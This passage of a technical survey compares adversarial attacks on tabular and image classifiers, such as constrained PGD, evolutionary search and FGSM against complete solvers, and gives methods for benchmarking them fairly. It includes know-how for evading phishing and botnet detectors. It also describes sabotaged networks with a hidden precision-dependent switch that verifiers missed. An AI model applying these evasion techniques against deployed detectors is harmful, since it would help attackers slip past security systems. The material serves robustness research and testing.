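CPGD (constrained PGD), one of the two attacks that Simonetto and colleagues proposed in 2021, builds the rules into the gradient. It turns each rule into a penalty, which is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

- For a = b, the penalty is the absolute difference between a and b.
- For a ≤ b, it is a − b if that is positive, and zero otherwise.
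- If two rules must both hold, their penalties add up.
- If either of two rules is enough, the smaller penalty applies.

If a loan must run for 36 or 60 months and the attack sets the term to 40, the penalty is 4, the distance to the nearest allowed term. At each step, CPGD follows the gradient of the loss minus all the penalties. After the step, it adjusts the example to satisfy the rules whose penalties it can't include in the gradient.

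The two goals can conflict, as the botnet record shows. If the loss is the negative of the score, then after the FGSM step the loss still pulls the kilobytes sent downwards with a strength of 1, while the penalty for the wrong total pulls them upwards with equal strength. The feature therefore stays at 26 and the rule stays broken. If the penalty had twice the weight, the feature would return to 30, and the attack would reach the valid example in the table once it had restored the connections and the protocol.

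### Evolutionary search

The other 2021 attack, MOEVA, doesn't use gradients. It starts with many copies of the original record, which is a good starting point because a real record obeys all the rules. In each generation it:

1. combines pairs of records by exchanging some of their feature values;
2. randomly alters features that the attacker may change, keeping each within its bounds;
3. scores every record on the probability of the correct class, the distance from the original and the total penalty;
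4. keeps records that no other record beats on all three scores, and fills any remaining places from the next best.

MOEVA needs the network's outputs but not its weights, so it also works on random forests.

### The ranking when only valid records count

Simonetto and colleagues compared the attacks on two neural networks, using 4,000 loan applications and 389 botnet records:

| Attack | Loans: any misclassified record | Loans: valid records only | Botnet: any misclassified record | Botnet: valid records only |
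|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver repair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CPGD | 22.03% | 9.85% | 17.57% | 0% |
| MOEVA | 99.90% | 97.48% | 100% | 100% |

If all misclassified records count, PGD ties with MOEVA on the botnet data and easily beats CPGD. If only valid records count, PGD's success rate drops to zero on both datasets, below CPGD's on the loan data. The study didn't include FGSM, but its single full step would be very unlikely to satisfy hundreds of rules that PGD's smaller steps broke.

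Simonetto and colleagues also used rules as a defence. They added features that each record whether exactly one of a pair of existing features is at or above its average, and required each new feature to stay consistent with its pair. This lowered MOEVA's success rate from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan network and from 100% to 0% on the botnet network. A longer search might still succeed against the botnet network, so the 0% doesn't prove that it is safe.

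### Adaptive and combined attacks

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy suspected that CPGD's search method was causing it to fail, so they designed CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD). It searches from two starting points, the original record and a random point nearby. Its steps begin large and halve when the loss stops improving, and each step keeps some of the previous step's direction. After every step, if an equation has a single feature on the left, such as a total, CAPGD recalculates that feature so that the equation holds.

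CAA (constrained adaptive attack) combines CAPGD with MOEVA. It runs CAPGD on every record, then runs the slower MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed.

They tested the attacks on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Records | Features | Rules linking features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Detect phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | Predict whether a borrower will repay | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 |
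| CTU-13 | Detect botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| WiDS | Predict survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 30 |

For each dataset they trained five kinds of neural network. They attacked only correctly classified records from the critical class, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans, with an L2 limit of 0.5. An invalid output counted as a failed attack. The paper reports accuracy under attack, which converts to these success rates, averaged over the five networks:

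| Dataset | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | CAPGD time | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 63.1% | 62.7% | 70.3% | 3 s | 95 s | 44 s |
| LCLD | 72.8% | 72.6% | 80.7% | 3 s | 70 s | 37 s |
| CTU-13 | 0% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 6 s | 113 s | 128 s |
| WiDS | 37.8% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 3 s | 61 s | 45 s |

CAPGD beat MOEVA on 10 of the 20 networks, including all five for intensive care, and MOEVA won on eight. Neither had any success on the other two. Success rates for URL and LCLD differed greatly between networks, which the averages don't show. On one loan network CAPGD reached 96.1% and MOEVA 64.0%, while on another CAPGD reached 61.0% and MOEVA 84.6%. The two attacks succeeded on partly different records, which is why CAA does better than either alone on three of the datasets.

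CPGD's success rate was never above 5.2% on these networks, and zero on all the loan and botnet networks. Its step sizes may partly explain this. According to the printed formula, the first step is a tenth of epsilon, and with ten iterations each later step is ten times smaller than the one before. If the steps are as long as the formula suggests, they add up to only about 11% of epsilon.

### Why gradients fail on the botnet data

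Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy applied the botnet rules in separate groups to find out which ones stopped CAPGD. With only the 34 rules that limit a packet to 1,500 bytes, CAPGD's success rate rose from zero to 100% on one network and 67% on another. With only the rule that two sums over 90 features must be equal, the success rate stayed at zero on all five networks. CAPGD's repair can't fix violations of a rule like that because neither side of the equation is a single feature.

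The number of rules also affects the success rate. Another group has 324 rules, each requiring one traffic statistic to be no larger than another. On the neural network TabNet, CAPGD's success rate was 55% with a random tenth of these rules, 12% with half of them and 1% with all of them.

MOEVA often failed on this data because it stopped too early. Extending its search from 100 to 1,000 generations raised CAA's success rate from 4% to 100% on one network and from 57% to nearly 100% on another. Almost every attack still failed on two networks. A longer search can also discard a valid adversarial example in favour of records that score better on other goals. This happened on one of the loan networks. Making the population ten times larger prevented it but took 3.4 times as long.

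### Rules written as logical formulas

*CGDTest* generalizes the penalty approach by turning a logical formula into a loss. The formula can describe the network's inputs, outputs or hidden values, and the loss is zero only when the formula holds. As in CPGD, "and" adds two losses, but "or" multiplies them, so the result is zero if either condition holds. CGDTest starts from a random input and repeatedly follows the combined gradient of this loss and the loss for the desired label. It stops when the network gives that label and the formula holds, or when time runs out.

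CGDTest's developers say it can handle tabular data, but their published tests use images and text. In the text test, the formula allowed changes only to names, such as those of people and places, and the tool succeeded on 73% of 100 tweets. The best specialised text attack reached 74% but took slightly longer overall.

The image test is one of the few to compare FGSM and complete solvers on the same networks. Each tool had 600 seconds per problem to find an adversarial example within an L-infinity limit of 0.2 or prove that none existed. A tool's score was the total time it took, plus 1,200 seconds for each failure. The worst score in the study, 780,000, implies 650 problems.

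| Tool | Score in seconds | Failures that the score implies |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 17,459 | At most 14 |
| CGDTest | 18,476 | At most 15 |
| FGSM | 43,221 | At most 36 |
| MIPVerify | 653,736 | At least 440 |
| Marabou | 703,057 | At least 522 |

FGSM therefore found adversarial examples for at least 94% of the problems, while the two solvers settled less than a third. Some networks had as many as 138 million parameters, far too many for these solvers, and an epsilon of 0.2 is very large for a photograph. The result reflects speed and scale more than which method searches better on a network that both can handle. FGSM also did not have to obey any domain rules. In a second test, which required the original label to rank second after the attack, CGDTest had by far the best score and FGSM could not be used.

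### A recent benchmark that includes FGSM

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested FGSM and four other white-box attacks on 11 tabular datasets, with all numerical features scaled to between 0 and 1. The target models were logistic regression and three kinds of neural network. On several datasets, FGSM had almost the same success rate as PGD at every epsilon, unlike in the image tests described earlier. But PGD did clearly better on some networks, such as the transformers trained on breast cancer data.

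These success rates don't measure how many records were valid, because the benchmark doesn't test domain rules. Its formula also counts records that the model misclassified before the attack. This matters for models such as logistic regression on the Higgs physics dataset, where clean accuracy was only 63.7%.

The benchmark does measure how many changed records are outliers, meaning that they lie too far from the rest of the data, taking correlations between features into account. With an epsilon of 0.3, nearly all FGSM examples were outliers on the Adult data, and all were on COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records. For DeepFool, the shares were 20% to 46% on Adult and 22% to 51% on COMPAS. The Carlini-Wagner attack had even lower shares, but it often hardly changed the records and had less success on these datasets. These shares are only a rough guide to validity, because an outlier can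 obey every rule and a record with a slightly wrong total may not be an outlier.

FGSM's effect on categories depended on the model. The benchmark stores each categorical feature as a set of columns, one per category, with a 1 in the correct column and 0 in the others. A change of 0.3 leaves a person partly in one category and partly in another. Against logistic regression, FGSM changed 40% to 52% of these columns on the datasets with categories. Against the neural networks, FGSM changed almost none of them, while PGD changed about half.

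PGD's random starting point is a simpler explanation for its ability to change categories than its projection step, which He et al. credit. Random noise pushes a column that holds 0 or 1 outside the valid range about half the time, and clipping then puts it back. The other half of the time, the column stays changed, even if the gradient for every category is zero. If this explanation is right, PGD was adding noise to the categories rather than searching for better ones.

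## How to compare FGSM and a constraint-based method fairly

A fair test runs FGSM and the solver on the same network and images, and allows both to make the same changes. Any difference in success rates then comes from how the methods search, how long they run, or an error in one of them. The steps below are in the order an experimenter would carry them out.

### Fix the network, the images and the settings

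A fair comparison uses a trained network and a random sample of its test images, both chosen before running either method. It excludes images that the network misclassifies, so that both success rates have the same denominator. Selecting images by how well an attack did on them can bias the comparison. One of the 2026 verification benchmarks left out images on which PGD had succeeded, and a set like that would make any gradient attack look weak.

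A fair comparison also requires fixing the settings in advance. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues made teams choose their tools' parameters before the final test problems became public. When Lin and colleagues compared their own attack, Constrained Gradient Descent, with Auto-PGD, they ran both for 100 iterations, but they had tuned three settings of their attack by grid search. Auto-PGD had only the number of iterations to set. Counting iterations leaves out the computation used for that tuning.

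The code also needs checking. *Evaluating the Evaluators* reports that Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one software library and 26% with another, on a scale that measures how close an attack comes to the best result of all the attacks tested. FGSM is much simpler, but a mistake in the pixel scale can still make its results wrong. A quick check is to run it on a linear classifier, where the smallest epsilon that works is easy to calculate by hand. Solvers can be checked on the competition's set of 100 problems built from logical formulas, 50 with a known counterexample and 50 with none.

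### Give both methods the same search set

A fair comparison uses the same epsilon, pixel range and list of changeable pixels for both methods. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the solver may change each listed pixel by at most epsilon in either direction, without going below 0 or above 1. Clipping FGSM's output to the 0-to-1 range enforces the same bounds. If the solver can handle only 32 pixels, FGSM should change only those 32 too. Running ordinary FGSM as well shows how much the 32-pixel limit lowers FGSM's success rate.

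It is best to choose an epsilon that is a whole number of 8-bit steps, as Lin and colleagues did. An epsilon of 0.1 is 25.5 steps, so rounding could move a pixel 26 steps from its original value and exceed the limit.

Both methods also need the same goal. To match untargeted FGSM on a ten-class network, a solver that looks for one wrong class at a time needs nine searches, and the time limit has to cover all nine. If the data has domain rules, only valid outputs should count for either method.

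Some restrictions are part of one method and can't be applied to both. For example, a solver that keeps the original activation pattern should still do so in the comparison, because removing that restriction would change the method being tested.

### Set the time limit before the test

An experimenter can give FGSM and a solver the same time limit, but FGSM will finish almost at once and the solver may need minutes. AttackBench gives each attack the same budget of forward and backward passes. This suits gradient attacks, but it would understate a solver's computation, because a solver does most of its work without running the network. Wall-clock time per image on stated hardware is a better measure. Some tools need a GPU and others need many CPUs, so Kaulen and colleagues let each team choose among machines of equal cost.

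Start-up time can distort a short test. The 2025 tools took between 0.9 and 14.2 seconds to start, while one benchmark of text classifiers allowed only 20 seconds per problem. The organisers measured the delay on tiny networks and adjusted each tool's time limits to compensate.

### Re-check every output on the deployed model

In a fair comparison, the tester rounds each changed image to the format in which it will be stored, checks that it is still within epsilon, and runs it through the network that people will use. At every iteration, Lin and colleagues rounded a copy of the current image, clipped it to the limit and classified it. If the copy failed to fool the network, the attack continued from the unrounded image. After a similar failure, a solver can require a margin further below zero and search again in the time that remains.

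A comparison is fairer if it recomputes the output for each counterexample instead of relying on the output the tool reports. Kaulen and colleagues discarded the reported outputs and reran every input in one standard program. Even so, some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another because of rounding. They therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed the required output by up to a millionth. Under the looser rule, 433 results that had counted as proofs became errors because a counterexample now contradicted them. Of these, 382 came from one tool, SobolBox.

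*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed how far a deployed network can differ from the one a solver analyses. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The paper presented MNIST networks that used differences like this as a hidden switch. One was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, went from 0.11% to 98.11% accuracy when it classified ten images at a time instead of one. Every verifier tested in the paper missed the switch that depended on precision.

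An ordinary network would vary far less than these deliberately sabotaged ones, but the re-check should still use the deployed model's precision, hardware and batch size.

### Record proofs, timeouts and errors separately

A solver can fail to return an adversarial example for several reasons, and a single "failed" column hides them.

| Outcome | What happened | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The changed input passed the re-check | All |
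| Proof of absence | A complete search ended and found no solution | Complete solvers |
| Failure without proof | The method finished but may have missed an adversarial example | FGSM, PGD, restricted solvers |
| Timeout | The time limit ran out | Mostly solvers |
| Error | The program crashed or claimed a success that failed the re-check | All |

Keep timeouts and errors in the denominator of the success rate. Leaving them out would reward a solver for giving up on difficult images.

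The verification competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout or crash, and −150 for a wrong answer, so one mistake cancels fifteen correct results. That penalty makes sense for a tool whose proofs people may rely on, but it is too harsh for an attack, where a bad output wastes only the time spent on it. The competition's rule for disagreements is more useful here. A tool that reports a counterexample must provide one that works. By the same rule, an FGSM image that lies in the search set and passes the re-check overrides a solver's proof that no such image exists.

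### Plot success against epsilon and against time

An attack can do well at one epsilon and badly at another, so *Evaluating the Evaluators* favours a curve across epsilons over a single number. The paper plots the model's accuracy under attack, but each curve starts at that model's clean accuracy, which makes different models hard to compare. Plotting the success rate on correctly classified images avoids this because every curve starts at zero.

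FGSM runs quickly at many epsilons, but repeating a complete search at each one could take days. If the solver can find the smallest change that works for each image, one set of searches gives the whole curve of success rate against epsilon. The success rate at any epsilon is the share of images whose smallest working change is no larger than that epsilon.

Plotting results against time shows whether the time limit decided the ranking. Yu and colleagues did this for PyCT. On the smaller image network, solving the newest constraints first began to overtake solving the oldest first only after about ten minutes, and it had a large lead after half an hour. A ten-minute test would have missed that lead.

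### Add PGD as a stronger reference

If a solver easily beats FGSM, the solver may be very good or FGSM may be a poor attack on that network. To help tell these apart, one can run PGD on the same search set, starting from several random points and counting a success at any step, not only the last.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps as a standard measure of robustness, but warns that the result is sensitive to the attack's settings. Evaluators should report the step size, the number of steps and the number of starting points, and add steps until the success rate stops rising. If FGSM still beats PGD, PGD's settings or gradient masking may be the cause.

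Testing with PGD alone is not enough when a network has a defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarises the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which includes using varied attacks, adapting attacks to the particular defence, and checking that each has converged. Variety matters because strong attacks miss different images. In Lin and colleagues' tests, every attack succeeded on some images where all the others failed. The share of images on which at least one method succeeded is therefore worth reporting, because it is a better lower bound on the network's vulnerability than any single method's success rate.

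### An invented example with 100 images

Suppose an experimenter runs FGSM and a complete solver on 100 correctly classified images and gets these invented counts:

| | Solver succeeds | Solver fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM succeeds | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| FGSM fails | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

FGSM's success rate is 85% and the solver's is 65%, a difference of 20 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 30 points. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results like these, uses only the 30 images on which the methods disagree. FGSM alone succeeds on 25 of them and the solver alone on 5. If neither method were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.0003.

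The solver's 35 failures consist of 20 timeouts and 15 proofs that no adversarial example exists. FGSM succeeded on 25 of those 35 images. At most 20 of the 25 can be timeouts, so on at least five images FGSM found an adversarial example that the solver had proved could not exist. Either the two methods searched different sets of perturbations or there is a bug, so the result is not a clear win for FGSM. McNemar's test can't detect this problem because it counts both proofs and timeouts as failures.

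The first step in finding the cause is to check whether each disputed FGSM image lies within the solver's bounds. If it doesn't, the two methods searched different sets. If it does, the next step is to fix the solver's pixel values to those of the FGSM image and see whether all the constraints hold. If they do, the solver missed a valid solution. If they don't, the solver's description of the network differs from the deployed model because of a coding mistake or rounding.

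Suppose there are exactly five contradictions and all five FGSM images have pixel values outside the valid range. FGSM's success rate then falls to 80%, but its lead within the time limit is still statistically significant (p ≈ 0.004). All 20 timeouts are now images on which FGSM found a valid adversarial example, so a complete solver would also succeed on them with enough time. The solver's success rate would then rise to 85%, above FGSM's 80%.

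### How much chance can change a result

A success rate from a small sample is imprecise. PyCT's 73% on the larger image network came from 100 images, which gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 64% to 81%. The same rate on 1,000 images would give an interval of about 70% to 76%. These intervals assume a random sample, but Yu and colleagues used the first 100 images in the test set. The intervals also don't show how much the rate would change on another network.

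Publishing the paired counts is as important as publishing the success rates. On those same 100 images, PyCT succeeded on 73 with the oldest constraints first and 59 with the newest first. If the 73 images included all 59, oldest-first would succeed alone on 14 images and newest-first alone on none, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.0001. If the two sets overlapped as little as possible, those counts would be 41 and 27, and the p-value would be about 0.11. Yu and colleagues report only the totals, so readers can't tell whether the difference is significant.

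When an attack uses random starts, 20 attempts on one image should not be treated as 20 independent images. Lin and colleagues counted each attack's successes on each image and compared the counts with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which handles paired numbers as McNemar's test handles paired yes-or-no results. They compared their attack with Auto-PGD in 16 combinations of dataset, defence and epsilon. With that many tests, one may look significant by chance, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 16. Against the strongest version of Auto-PGD, which used their own new loss, 11 of the 16 differences were significant at this stricter threshold. Anyone testing FGSM against a solver at several epsilons should make the same correction.

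### Which method suits which purpose

The best method depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), for example, uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test because it takes very little compute. This is a reasonable use of a quick test, since the result is only one part of a wider security score.

| Purpose | Suitable method | What the success rate can support |
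|---|---|---|
| Quick screening | FGSM at several epsilons | A high rate shows that the network is vulnerable. A low rate doesn't show that it is robust. |
| Training | FGSM with a safeguard against catastrophic overfitting, or PGD | The training attack's own rate is poor evidence. Use PGD and AutoAttack on held-out images. |
| Debugging | DeepCheck or a concolic tester on a small network | Individual examples show which pixels or units change the label. The rate depends heavily on the pixel and time limits. |
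| Finding the smallest change | A complete solver on a small network, otherwise an attack such as Carlini-Wagner | The rate may be close to 100% and means little without the distances. Only a complete solver can prove that a change is the smallest. |
| Proof of robustness | A complete solver | The share of images with a proof matters more than the success rate. Each proof covers only its search set and the solver's version of the network. |
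| Realistic attack | An attack that obeys the domain rules and uses only the access a real attacker would have | The rate for valid outputs estimates the risk from that attacker. A stronger attack could still do better. |
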